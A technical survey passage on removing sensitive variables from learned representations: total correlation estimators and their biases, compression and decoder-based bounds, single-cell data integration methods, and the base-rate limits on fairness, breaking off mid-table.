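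The α term trains each b_j to predict its own c_j. The γ term is a total correlation that treats z as a single block, and it equals I(z;b) + TC(b). It lets the coordinates within z depend on one another, but penalises any dependence between z and b or among the b_j. After training, the user deletes the b_j for the variables they want to remove. The hospital could remove sex for one developer, and sex and age for another, without training a new encoder or collecting these variables for new patients.

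The γ term addresses Kehrenberg and colleagues' objection that reserving a coordinate for c can leave other cues to c in the rest of the code. If b predicts c perfectly and z is independent of b, then z is also independent of c. If the prediction is imperfect, the limit is

I(z;c) ≤ I(z;b) + H(c|b)

If b identifies sex correctly for 90% of patients, H(c|b) can be as high as 0.33 nats. The released part of the code could then contain almost half of the information about sex, even if the γ term is zero.

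If age and sex are correlated among the hospital's patients, two coordinates that predict them perfectly must also be dependent, so the γ term cannot reach zero. Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE on synthetic shapes with correlated factors, crime data and celebrity photographs. On the crime data and photographs, it traded off fairness and accuracy at least as well as earlier disentangling methods for most of the subgroups they examined. *README* (2020) similarly uses a total correlation term to keep three blocks of a code independent. Both methods estimate this term with an adversary.

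### Why the exact value is out of reach

With 50,000 training images and a batch of 64, computing q(z) exactly for each code in the batch takes 3.2 million evaluations of q(z|x). The encoder would also have to re-encode all 50,000 images at every training step.

*Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) uses a direct Monte Carlo estimate with large samples, on the grounds that heavy computation is acceptable for a measure used to evaluate models after training.

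Even an exact calculation over the training set can mislead. Suppose a code has ten coordinates, whose means are independent and standard normal across all possible patients, and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the population, TC(z) is 0. But 50,000 codes are so sparse in ten dimensions that they hardly overlap, and a set of isolated clusters is not a product of independent distributions. If the encoder's noise is independent across coordinates,

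TC(z) = Σ I(x;z_j) − I(x;z)

Each coordinate holds 2.3 nats of information about x, and together these sum to 23.1 nats. The whole code can hold at most ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, about which of the 50,000 training images produced it. The total correlation on the training set is therefore 12.3 nats.

### Averages over a batch

The simplest shortcut is to average q(z|x) over a batch of M images instead of all N. Kim and Mnih tried this with codes that did not come from the batch. Such a code is usually far from every code in the batch, so the estimated joint density is almost zero. The estimated density of each coordinate is much more accurate, because the batch nearly always contains a code with a similar value for that coordinate. Even with 10,000 images and ten coordinates, the resulting estimates of total correlation were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

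If the codes come from images in the batch, the estimate is usually too high instead, because each code lies close to the centre of its own image's distribution, which has a weight of 1/M in the average when it should have 1/N.

Chen and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, minibatch-weighted sampling, keeps the code's own image but divides by the size of the dataset as well:

ln q(z_i) ≈ ln [ (1/NM) Σ q(z_i|x_j) ]

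The sum runs over the batch, and the same formula applies to each coordinate. Chen and colleagues note that the formula underestimates the average of ln q(z). The total correlation estimate subtracts the logarithms for the single coordinates, which are also too low, so it is not necessarily a lower bound.

The second, minibatch stratified sampling, gives the code's own image its correct weight. With M other images x_1 to x_M, the estimate of q(z_i) is

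(1/N) q(z_i|x_i) + (1/M) Σ q(z_i|x_m) + ((N − M)/NM) q(z_i|x_M)

where the sum runs from m = 1 to M − 1. The weights add up to 1, and the estimate of the density is unbiased. By Jensen's inequality, its logarithm is still too low on average. This bias shrinks as the batch grows and disappears when the estimate covers the whole dataset.

### A constant offset and an error that moves

Take N = 50,000, ten coordinates and an encoder that ignores its input, so that all the codes overlap fully. The true total correlation is 0. Weighted sampling gives ln q(z) − ln N for the joint density and ln q(z_j) − ln N for each coordinate. Subtracting the ten single-coordinate terms from the joint one leaves

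(10 − 1) × ln 50,000 = 97.4 nats

Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion by a more general route in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*. They show that weighted sampling adds ln N to each entropy estimate, where N is the size of the dataset. Total correlation is the sum of ten marginal entropies minus the joint entropy, so nine of these constants remain. Even a batch containing the whole dataset would leave an error of 97.4 nats, so the estimator is inconsistent. But ln N does not depend on the encoder's weights, so the offset has zero gradient, and Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that it does not harm training.

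The error from small batches depends on the encoder. The table gives approximate values for batches of 64, first for the encoder that ignores its input and then for the one with ten narrow, independent coordinates. The population value is 0 for both.

| Estimate of TC(z), in nats | Fully overlapping codes | Narrow codes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, over 50,000 images | 0 | 12 |
| Batch average, codes from outside the batch | 0 | hundreds below zero |
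| Batch average, codes from the batch | 0 | 18 |
| Weighted sampling | 97 | 115 |
| Stratified sampling | 0 | 12 or more |

Weighted sampling gives an estimate 97.4 nats above the plain batch average in both columns. The other 18 nats appear only when the codes are narrow, so the encoder can reduce them by adding noise or shutting off coordinates. Shutting off one of the ten coordinates would lower the estimate by about 2.2 nats, although the population value is 0 before and after. With small batches, a penalty on estimated total correlation therefore acts partly as a penalty on information about x, and beta-TCVAE was designed to avoid increasing that penalty.

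Ze Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*. For narrow, independent codes with K ≥ 5 coordinates, they derive an error of order (K − 1) ln M. Shutting off one coordinate reduces this to (K − 2) ln M, so a model may lose coordinates its designers wanted to keep.

They also tested both sampling methods on normally distributed codes with known total correlation. Stratified sampling was fairly accurate with fewer than four coordinates. With more, it overestimated total correlation when the true value was low. They could not follow one part of the published code for this method, and their own version came closer to the true values. They report that weighted sampling tends to underestimate total correlation, which is hard to reconcile with their derivation or with the offset.

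Larger batches reduce the error, but the theory does not guarantee that a practical batch will be large enough. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the bias of an entropy estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N in any number of dimensions, where N is the number of examples in the average. But the constant multiplying 1/N can grow exponentially with dimension. For the ten narrow coordinates it is about 10²⁰, so the bound is too large to be useful for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

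Their experiments went better than this suggests. They estimated the divergence between q(z) and the prior for autoencoders trained on faces, with codes of 32 to 128 numbers. Estimates from 256 images were reasonable for every model, including one with a true value of about 1,910 nats. But an error of ten nats, though negligible next to 1,910, would invalidate a claim that total correlation is close to zero.

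The sampling errors seem to matter less in training. Chen and colleagues used large batches to limit the bias, then found that smaller ones were still effective on synthetic faces. Weighted and stratified sampling performed similarly in their preliminary tests.

### FactorVAE's classifier

Kim and Mnih avoid densities by training a classifier to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. To make the shuffled codes, they permute each coordinate separately across a batch, so a code may take its first number from one patient and its second from another. This breaks any dependence between coordinates while preserving the distribution of each. If a(z) is the classifier's probability that a code is real, then

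TC(z) ≈ E[ln (a(z)/(1 − a(z)))]

with the average taken over real codes. The formula is exact for a perfect classifier. Each training step first updates the autoencoder, using the current classifier to estimate total correlation. It then updates the classifier on real codes and on shuffled codes from a second batch.

A classifier that always answers 50% gives an estimate of 0, whether or not the coordinates are independent. An adversary's failure to predict c is ambiguous in the same way. On the images of shapes, Kim and Mnih found that the classifier's estimate was consistently lower than the true total correlation. The true value still fell during training, and it fell further with a larger γ, so the gradient was useful. The estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because an overconfident classifier can push it above the true value.

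The classifier also brings back the inner optimisation that variational penalties were meant to remove, and it can lag behind the encoder. Kim and Mnih found training stable with codes of ten numbers and batches of 64, which they attribute to the small size of the codes and the overlap between real and shuffled ones. But Chen and colleagues doubled FactorVAE's training time and tried penalty weights of up to 80 because of the underestimation, and with fully connected networks FactorVAE still did worse than a beta-VAE on the images of shapes.

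Researchers have continued to use trained classifiers and similar networks. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies FactorVAE's approach to discrete codes. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) measures whether observed variables are still dependent once the code is known. It trains a network to estimate

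r = 2P/(P + Q)

where P is the joint density and Q the product of the separate ones. This ratio always lies between 0 and 2, whereas P/Q can be arbitrarily large. It equals twice the probability that a perfect version of FactorVAE's classifier would output.

A bounded ratio is easier to learn, but strong dependence is still hard to measure because total correlation depends on ln(P/Q) = ln(r/(2 − r)), which is sensitive to small errors when r is close to 2. For example, when ln(P/Q) is 10, r is 1.9999, and a network output that is 0.001 too low reduces the estimated logarithm to 7.5.

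### Assuming normal codes

If the codes are normally distributed, no neural network is necessary. With R as the correlation matrix of the coordinates,

TC(z) = −½ ln det R

Two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 give 0.83 nats, as in the first table. Small samples also bias the formula much less. For ten independent normal coordinates and 64 codes, it overestimates total correlation by less than half a nat on average.

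The formula detects only correlation, so it misses other kinds of dependence. If codes are spread evenly around a circle, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the formula gives 0, yet knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. Ze Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in DIP-VAE, a method that penalises covariances directly. In a model trained on coloured rooms, two coordinates were almost uncorrelated but clearly dependent, and both encoded wall colour. A method that minimises covariances will always score well on this formula, even if the coordinates it learns are far from independent.

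### Adding up mutual information

*Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) breaks total correlation into a chain:

TC(z) = I(z_1;z_2) + I(z_1,z_2;z_3) + … + I(z_1,…,z_{K−1};z_K)

It also offers a tree version, which repeatedly splits the coordinates into halves and adds the mutual information between the two halves at each split. Both versions are exact and have nine terms for ten coordinates. An existing bound can then replace each term. If every replacement is a lower bound, the sum is also a lower bound, but the nine underestimates add up.

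Zihao Chen (2023) measured these errors in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, using four normally distributed coordinates and four bounds. The error and variance of the estimates grew as the true total correlation rose from 1 to 10, and the variance grew fastest for CLUB, the upper bound used in FairEnc. A neural network trained on examples with known total correlation corrected much of the error, although its advantage depends on training examples that resemble the real codes.

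The measured errors may be unreliable because the paper gives the true total correlation as −ln det Σ, omitting the factor of ½. If the experiments used this formula, the real range was 0.5 to 5 nats, and even a perfect estimator would have appeared to make errors that grew with total correlation. The missing factor would not explain the growing variance. The paper's own explanation is importance sampling implicit in the decomposition, but the decomposition is an exact identity and introduces no error.

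### What samples can establish

McAllester's limit on high-confidence lower bounds applies to every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution. With N samples, the limit for mutual information is 2 ln N + 5, or 26.6 nats when N is 50,000. For a KL divergence, it is ln N, or 10.8 nats, even if one distribution is known exactly and the samples come only from the other.

The KL result can be proved by replacing a fraction 1/N of a distribution Q with another distribution P. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from P, in which case they are distributed exactly like samples from Q. A lower bound that is reliable for the mixture will therefore rarely exceed ln N on samples from Q, however large the divergence of P from Q is.

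Total correlation is a KL divergence, so the same problem affects FactorVAE's classifier, which uses only samples. Weighted and stratified sampling also use the known density q(z|x), and the formula for normal codes assumes that the codes are normally distributed. McAllester suggests estimating entropies separately and subtracting them. Each estimate is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

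A hospital that wants to demonstrate independence needs an upper limit on total correlation, which it cannot get from samples alone. Suppose two continuous coordinates are identical for one patient in a million and independent for everyone else. Their total correlation is infinite, yet a sample of 50,000 patients has a 95% chance of containing no such patient. A huge total correlation may also matter little in practice, since the dependence in this example affects almost nobody.

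### When a biased estimate is good enough

A training signal only has to push the encoder in a useful direction, and the 97-nat offset does not affect that direction. A user can partly compensate for a classifier that underestimates total correlation by raising γ. The small-batch error deserves more attention because it rewards the encoder for adding noise and leaving coordinates unused. To check for it, a user can shuffle the encoder's means and variances across patients, separately for each coordinate, and run the estimator on the result. The shuffled codes have independent coordinates, so the estimate is roughly the estimator's bias when the true total correlation is zero. If that bias changes during training, a lower estimate on the original codes may not mean less dependence.

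Total correlation estimates usually have errors too large to prove that c has been removed from z. In principle, the hospital could calculate I(z;c) as TC(z,c) − TC(z). But when c is sex, I(z;c) is at most 0.69 nats, and each of the two estimates could be wrong by more than ten nats, so the errors would have to cancel almost perfectly for the result to be useful.

The estimate should also describe the codes that the hospital releases. Ze Cheng and colleagues prove that randomly sampled codes can have a low total correlation even when the total correlation of their means is arbitrarily high. In one of their examples, the second coordinate's mean is always a tenth of the first's, so the total correlation of the means is infinite. But the encoder adds so much noise to the second coordinate that the total correlation of the sampled codes is only about 0.005 nats. They therefore penalise the noise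 as well, which nearly eliminated the difference between the two total correlations on images of shapes, at least as measured by the formula for normally distributed codes.

Creager and colleagues use their adversary's estimate only for training. They evaluate FFVAE with new classifiers trained on held-out data, and they delete or keep the sensitive coordinates depending on the test.

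## Whether a stronger penalty removes the right information

The simplest way to strengthen a variational penalty is to compress the code harder, because a code that holds less information overall can also hold less about c. But compression does not target c specifically. If c is a patient's sex, compression may discard signs of disease while leaving sex easy to predict from the code.

The encoder computes z from x alone, so I(z;c) ≤ I(z;x). We can use this inequality to guarantee removal only when the code is nearly empty. To guarantee through compression alone that I(z;c) stays below 0.02 nats, the hospital has to keep I(z;x) below 0.02 nats as well. The code then holds at most 0.02 nats about any disease. For a disease that affects half the patients, no classifier using such a code could be right more than about 60% of the time.

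Gupta and colleagues saw this problem in Jiaming Song and others' method, which uses I(z;x) as an upper bound on I(z;c) alongside an adversary. On the Adult census data, Song's method was competitive with theirs when the gap in positive rates had to be small, but it could not reach higher accuracy when they allowed a larger gap. They attribute this to the bound, which penalises all the information z holds about x.

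### How far the conditional decoder helps

Under the bound of Moyer and colleagues, storing c in the code should not improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already receives c. This holds only if the decoder uses c. Foster and colleagues point out that a conditional variational autoencoder can ignore c in both of its networks and behave like a plain one. Storing c (here, sex) in the code then improves the reconstruction again, so training encourages the encoder to keep it.

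Their results on Adult suggest that this is a practical problem. A classifier predicted gender with 79.6% accuracy from the original data, 76.4% from the codes of a plain autoencoder and 77.8% from those of a conditional one. Always guessing the majority gender gives 67.5%. Neither autoencoder had an extra penalty on c. Gitiaux and Rangwala reduced leakage by compressing harder, so a decoder conditioned on c can help, but the conditioning alone is not enough.

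Even if the decoder uses c perfectly, the reconstruction term protects only information that helps rebuild the image. Suppose a small lesion brightens 20 pixels by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in half the patients. Many decoders train on half the squared error, which is equivalent to assuming noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel. Recording the lesion would improve the reconstruction term by 0.025 nats but add 0.69 nats to the compression penalty, so the encoder drops it. A slight shift in the patient's position changes thousands of pixels, so the encoder is far more likely to keep it. The supervised version of the penalty also rewards predicting y, which protects information about the disease the hospital trains for, but not about a disease that a developer wants to study later.

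### Slack that grows with the image

If the compression term is exact, the gap between Moyer and colleagues' bound and the true I(z;c) is

E[KL(p(x|z,c) ‖ p̂(x|z,c))]

where p is the true distribution of images for a given code and sex, and p̂ is the decoder's version. This slack adds up over the whole image, whereas I(z;c) for a binary c never exceeds 0.69 nats.

Suppose an X-ray has 256 by 256 pixels, which are independent and normally distributed given the code and the sex. If the decoder uses the correct standard deviation for each pixel but gets each mean slightly wrong, by δ standard deviations, the expected reconstruction loss rises by δ²/2 nats per pixel.

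| Error in each pixel's mean | Slack per pixel, in nats | Slack for the whole image, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 | 328 |
| 0.01 standard deviations | 0.00005 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 standard deviations | 0.0000005 | 0.03 |

Even the very accurate decoder in the middle row leaves slack almost five times as large as the most that any code can reveal about sex. Gupta and colleagues also note that real decoders usually need either a complex model or the assumption that the features are independent given the code. If neighbouring pixels share variation that the code does not explain, with a correlation of 0.5 in each of the 32,768 pairs, the independence assumption alone adds about 4,700 nats to the slack.

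The slack affects training because it depends on what the encoder stores, whereas a constant slack would have no gradient. With equal weights on compression and reconstruction, keeping sex in the code lowers the loss if it improves the reconstruction by more than 0.69 nats, or about 0.00001 nats per pixel. An improvement of that size could easily arise if the decoder uses z slightly better than its separate input c.

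The effect of a given β also depends on the size of the image. If the hospital enlarges every pixel into a block of 16 identical ones, a decoder that treats pixels as independent counts the same evidence 16 times. This makes the reconstruction term 16 times larger but leaves the compression term unchanged, so β must be 16 to compress as strongly as a β of 1 did before. An adversary that reads only the code does not have this problem.

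### Recognising a code instead of rebuilding an image

Gupta and colleagues' matching network avoids the decoder. If f is its score for a patient's input and a code, and M is the number of codes compared, all from people with the same value of c, the contrastive estimate is

I(z;x|c) ≥ E ln [ e^f(z,x,c) / ((1/M) Σ e^f(z_j,x,c)) ]

where the sum includes the patient's own code. If all the codes score the same, the estimate is 0. If the patient's own code scores far above the rest, it is ln M. Since all the candidates have the same sex, a code that stores sex is no easier to pick out, and the encoder gains nothing by storing it. The network has to recognise a match, which doesn't require a model of every pixel.

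In a comparison on Adult, the reconstruction bound gave high accuracy but large gaps in positive rates between women and men, while the contrastive bound reached smaller gaps. Gupta and colleagues argue that a good reconstruction has to preserve most of the information in the data, whereas the contrastive network can rely on a few high-level features. They measured decisions but not leakage. Adult is also a census table, where the slack from a decoder should be much smaller than for images, so they did not test the contrastive bound where it should help most.

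On health records of about 51,000 patients, with nine age groups as c, Gupta and colleagues' full method scored 0.319 for its range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, while Moyer and colleagues' penalty scored 0.191. Besides using the contrastive estimate, Gupta and colleagues give c to the task classifier during training, so that the code does not have to contain the part of y that c already predicts. In a separate comparison on Adult, this change alone allowed much smaller gaps for a slight loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that if y depends on a combination of x and c, the code may predict y well in training but be useless to a developer who does not have c.

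The contrastive estimate also has slack because it cannot exceed ln M, and this slack grows with the information in the code rather than the number of pixels. With M = 128 and a code that holds 23 nats about the input, the upper bound on I(z;c) is at least 18 nats, however good the network is. Closing that gap would require comparing each input with about ten billion codes. The method therefore suits small codes for large images better than codes meant to serve many purposes.

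### A test on single cells

Biologists face the same problem when they combine measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The variable c is the source of the cells, and the rest of the code should still show each cell's type. In *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects*, Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues (2025) tested heavier compression and stronger adversaries on five pairs of datasets with large differences between sources.

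| Tissue | Sources to combine | Cells or nuclei from each |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic islets | mouse and human | 263,140 and 192,203 |
| Skin | mouse and human | 9,816 and 24,100 |
| Retina | organoids (tissue grown in a laboratory) and adult tissue | 43,505 and 54,491 |
| Fat | whole cells and nuclei | 28,465 and 57,599 |
| Retina, from a large atlas | whole cells and nuclei | 265,767 and 1,775,529 |

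The evaluation used three main scores. The batch-mixing score, iLISI, is high when a cell's nearest neighbours in the code come from both sources. Normalised mutual information (NMI) compares clusters of codes with known cell types. Moran's I measures finer differences within a cell type by checking whether cells with similar codes still have similar gene activity, relative to the data before integration.

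Hrovatin and colleagues raised the weight on the KL term of a conditional variational autoencoder. Measured mixing between sources improved and the preservation of cell types declined, as expected from indiscriminate compression. The mixing score improved only because some coordinates of the code had shrunk to nearly zero for every cell and no longer influenced which cells counted as neighbours. After the researchers rescaled every coordinate to the same spread, a higher KL weight neither improved mixing nor reduced the preservation of cell types. Finer variation within cell types still declined, so the heavier penalty had removed useful detail while leaving the source of the cells identifiable.

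Rescaling works here because the codes are the encoder's means, without noise. Suppose a coordinate's mean varies across cells with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A code sampled with that noise contains only about 0.00005 nats of information in that coordinate, and rescaling cannot recover more. The mean itself still contains all the information, and multiplying it by 100 makes it easy to read. Standardising adversarial codes exposed gender in the same way.

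### Why matching distributions mixes cell types

Stronger adversaries caused a different kind of damage by mixing unrelated cell types. As Hrovatin and colleagues raised the adversary's weight on the pancreas data, acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, became mixed with immune cells. At the most extreme settings, insulin-producing beta cells mixed with them too. GLUE, an established adversarial method, also mixed unrelated cell types in the pancreas, and it merged fat cells with the stem and progenitor cells that can develop into them. The autoencoder without an adversary kept these types apart.

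A stronger penalty can remove information about cell type when the proportions of cell types differ between sources. Suppose 30% of the mouse cells are acinar and 70% are beta cells, while the human sample has 10% and 90%. A code z that identifies cell types perfectly and contains nothing else about species still holds 0.03 nats of information about the species label c, and the best adversary can predict the species correctly 60% of the time. To make z independent of c, the encoder must give at least 20% of the mouse cells the same codes as human cells of the other type.

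A perfect kernel or variational penalty would force the same mixing, because the requirement that I(z;c) = 0 causes it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their own non-adversarial penalty may over-correct when populations differ. They suggest lowering its weight, which allows some difference between the groups' codes. GLUE instead gives less weight to cells from unbalanced populations, which it identifies in a preliminary round of integration. Hrovatin and colleagues found that this did not prevent mixing, possibly because the preliminary clusters were inaccurate.

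Adversaries work better when c marks a technical difference. *Liam tackles complex multimodal single-cell data integration challenges* (2024) describes a method with an adjustable adversary weight. When c identified replicates (repeated measurements under the same condition), increasing the weight mixed the replicates and preserved differences between conditions over a wide range of settings. When c identified samples, which could also differ in condition, increasing the weight gradually removed the biological differences.

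Hrovatin and colleagues found something similar in skin. When the data included healthy and diseased samples from both humans and mice, GLUE matched diseased human cells to diseased mouse cells better than any other method. After the researchers removed the diseased human samples, GLUE mixed diseased mouse cells with healthy human cells much more.

### A prior with several centres and a round trip

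Hrovatin and colleagues' remedy keeps the conditional autoencoder and makes two changes. They replace the standard normal prior with the VampPrior, which Jakub Tomczak and Max Welling introduced in 2017. It is a weighted mixture

p(z) = Σ w_l q(z|u_l)

where each u_l is an artificial cell that the model learns during training, and the encoder turns it into one component of the prior. A standard normal prior pulls all cells towards a single centre. With several centres, beta cells from both species can gather in one place and immune cells in another. If a cell's code distribution coincides with one of five equally weighted components, the KL penalty is at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Under a standard normal prior, a code with the same spread as the prior and a mean 3 units from the centre would cost 4.5 nats.

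Mixing improved once the prior had at least two components, and about five were enough. The components corresponded more closely to cell types than to species, which fits this explanation. However, Hrovatin and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the prior improves mixing.

Hrovatin and colleagues also add a cycle-consistency loss. The model encodes a mouse cell as z, decodes z as if it came from a human, and encodes the result again as z′. The loss is the squared distance between z and z′. Because it compares each cell only with its own translated version, it does not push acinar cells towards immune cells to balance the proportions of cell types in the two species. They standardise the codes within each batch before measuring the distance, so that the encoder cannot lower the loss by shrinking the codes.

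A cycle-consistency loss of zero does not show that z contains no information about c. If the encoder and decoder both ignore c and reconstruction is perfect, the round trip returns the original cell and code, so the loss is zero even if the code identifies the species with certainty. Like Moyer and colleagues' penalty, the method therefore needs a decoder that uses c, and it gives no upper bound on I(z;c).

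A stronger penalty can also match the wrong cells. Suppose z is a single, normally distributed number that measures how active a cell is, and the encoder reverses its sign for human cells only. Both species still have the same distribution of codes, a decoder that knows the species can rebuild every cell, and the cycle-consistency loss is zero. But the most active mouse cells share codes with the least active human ones. Foster and colleagues prove that correct translation between groups cannot be guaranteed when such symmetries exist. They can rule out the problem under additional assumptions, including linear decoders and codes that are not normally distributed. With a lopsided mixture of cell types, reversing the sign would change the distribution of codes, so the problem may be less common in real tissue.

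Aliee, Kapl and colleagues (2023), in *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity*, also change the prior, but they split the code into two parts. The prior for one part depends on known biology, such as cell type or disease, and the prior for the other depends on the batch. The biological part can therefore differ between batches when their biology does. But the user has to supply biological labels, which Hrovatin and colleagues' method does not need.

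### Results and limits of the remedy

The combined method mixed sources significantly better than the basic autoencoder on most of the five datasets, and usually preserved biology about as well. GLUE and Seurat, a widely used non-neural method, mixed sources more thoroughly than the combined method but lost more of the variation within cell types on all five datasets. scVI, a popular conditional autoencoder, preserved slightly more of that variation but mixed sources much less on nearly all the datasets.

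Müller cells support the retina's neurons. Those in organoids should resemble Müller cells from the edge of the retina and differ from a group at its centre. The combined method reproduced this pattern, GLUE merged all three groups, and scVI failed to align the organoid cells with those from the edge.

With the diseased human skin samples removed, the combined method also mixed diseased mouse cells with healthy human ones, though less than GLUE did. No method consistently matched diabetic beta cells across species. Hrovatin and colleagues ran each setting only three times and chose the best settings using the same scores they then reported. scvi-tools' *SysVI*, the user guide to the published software, recommends scVI when differences between sources are small, and advises training several models and picking the best.

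For the hospital, the main gap is that Hrovatin and colleagues did not train probes to predict c from the finished codes. Good mixing among neighbours makes data easier to combine, but a classifier may still identify the source from a direction in the codes that has little effect on distances.

### Better penalties or better adversaries

The study provides good evidence against using a strong adversary on unbalanced populations. It does not show that variational penalties are better in general, because raising the KL weight also failed and the successful remedy is neither an adversary nor a bound on I(z;c). To test that, researchers would need to compare whole ranges of penalty weights. Li, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Trade-off between conservation of biological variation and batch effect removal*, where they traced the best available trade-offs for scVI with two penalties,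 MMD and a learned estimate of mutual information. A similar comparison could include an adversary, Moyer and colleagues' penalty, the contrastive bound and cycle-consistency, all with the same encoder.

Simulated cells would make the comparison more informative, because researchers could set the proportions of cell types. With equal proportions, a good method should remove c and keep the types apart. With unequal proportions, it should stop reducing leakage at the level that the types alone explain, which is 0.03 nats in the example above. If every method began to mix types at that level, the cause would be the target. If adversaries mixed them earlier, or with equal proportions, the cause would be adversarial training itself. The test should also include an adversary that compares cells only within a known type.

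Enlarging the inputs by repeating pixels, as in the proposed test of adversarial training, would also test whether decoder slack matters in practice. If it does, methods with a decoder should leave more of c in the code as the input grows, even with β retuned, while the amount left by adversarial training or the contrastive bound should change little.

The scores used to judge these methods need as much scrutiny as the methods themselves. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) trained a simple three-layer network that beat all the leading methods on standard scores while distorting the biology. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, by Rautenstrauch and Ohler, shows that silhouette scores, which were among the scores Foster and colleagues used, cannot reliably measure batch-effect removal or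 the preservation of biology. Good results on easy datasets also reveal little, since *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* found that even methods with poor overall results did well on a common pancreas task.

Probes for c within each cell type, trained on both standardised means and randomly drawn codes, would measure leakage more directly. Probes for cell type, and for finer differences not used in training, would show what else the encoder had discarded. The better penalty would be the one that left less of c for any given amount of this other information preserved, and continued to do so as the inputs grew. If a type-aware adversary did equally well, it would have the advantage of being easier to train, since it needs no decoder.

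## What removal costs in accuracy and fairness

When c and y are related, as sex and edema (fluid in the lungs) can be, a code that is fully invariant to c must lose some information about y. A better adversary or penalty cannot prevent this loss.

### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members with y = 1, such as the share of women who have edema. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that base rates limit every yes-or-no classifier that uses an invariant code. Let π_w and π_m be the base rates of women and men, and e_w and e_m the classifier's error rates. Invariant codes have the same distribution in both groups, so the classifier flags the same share p of each. If 20% of women have edema and it flags 30% of women, at least 10% of women are false alarms. In general, a group's error rate is at least |π − p|, so

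e_w + e_m ≥ |π_w − p| + |p − π_m| ≥ |π_w − π_m|

In the edema test data of Parikh and colleagues, the base rates are 20.5% for women and 30.9% for men. By the bound, the two groups' error rates must therefore sum to at least 10.4%, so at least one group has an error rate of 5.2% or more. A classifier could reach this minimum by finding every case of edema and wrongly flagging 10.4% of women, in which case all of its errors would be on women. The gap in base rates is artificial, because Parikh and colleagues had removed half of the women's positive images. If they hadn't, the base rates would be about 34% for women and 31% for men, and the bound would be only about 3%.

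The bound sets a minimum for combined error, not for the increase over ordinary training. An edema classifier that misclassifies a quarter of each group already has a combined error of 0.50, so a minimum of 0.104 need not increase its error. The bound matters most when the task is easy or the groups' base rates differ widely.

Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, use a similar limit in terms of information. If I(z;c) = 0, then

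I(z;y) ≤ I(z;y|c) ≤ H(y|c)

so the code has to give up at least I(y;c) of the information about y. With equal numbers of women and men, this is 0.007 of 0.57 nats for edema, or about 1%. With base rates of 20% and 62%, it is 0.09 of 0.68 nats, or 14%.

If removal is incomplete, the combined error is at least the base-rate gap minus the gap in positive rates. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult census data, where the base-rate gap is 0.197. An adversary with a weight of 5 reduced the gap in positive rates from 0.189 to 0.032, while the combined error rose only from 0.275 to 0.295. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap by only 0.004 more and increased the combined error to 0.360. The bound was about 0.17 at both weights, so it doesn't explain this last increase in error.

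### Full and within-class invariance

If z is fully invariant to c, any classifier that uses only z flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. Within-class invariance means that z is independent of c among people with the same y, or I(z;c|y) = 0. A classifier that uses only z then satisfies equalised odds, which means it flags the same share of sick women as sick men, and the same share of healthy women as healthy men.

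The two criteria conflict when base rates differ. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their positive rates differ by

(π_m − π_w) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless. Suppose a classifier flags 75% of patients with edema and 25% of those without it, whatever their sex. With the base rates above, it flags 35.3% of women and 40.5% of men.

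Within-class invariance doesn't impose a minimum error, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, but it has other drawbacks. In the same example, a flagged woman has a 44% chance of having edema and a flagged man 57%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites a proof that when base rates differ, any imperfect classifier that satisfies equalised odds will have such a difference. Within-class invariance can also hide severity. If women's edema is usually more advanced at diagnosis, the encoder has to give women and men with different degrees of illness the same codes.

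Within-class invariance is more robust than overall invariance when prevalence changes. If a disease becomes more common in women but looks the same on an X-ray, the codes of sick women and sick men still match, but the overall distributions of women's and men's codes no longer do, because a larger share of the women are sick.

### Tests on seven tasks

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used normalizing flows because these had removed information about c more reliably than a single adversary. For the tabular data, they trained 1,800 models with three seeds, seven penalty strengths and four differences in base rates. They did 60 runs on the X-ray tasks. They measured leakage from the tabular codes with five kinds of probe, and used the same decision threshold for both groups in every classifier.

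The table gives results after half the positive cases were removed from one group, which was women for the X-ray tasks and the group with the lower base rate for the tabular data. Each cell shows ordinary training, full invariance and within-class invariance, in that order.

| Task | AUROC for the task | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
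| High-level job (Dutch census) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Violent crime (US communities) | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
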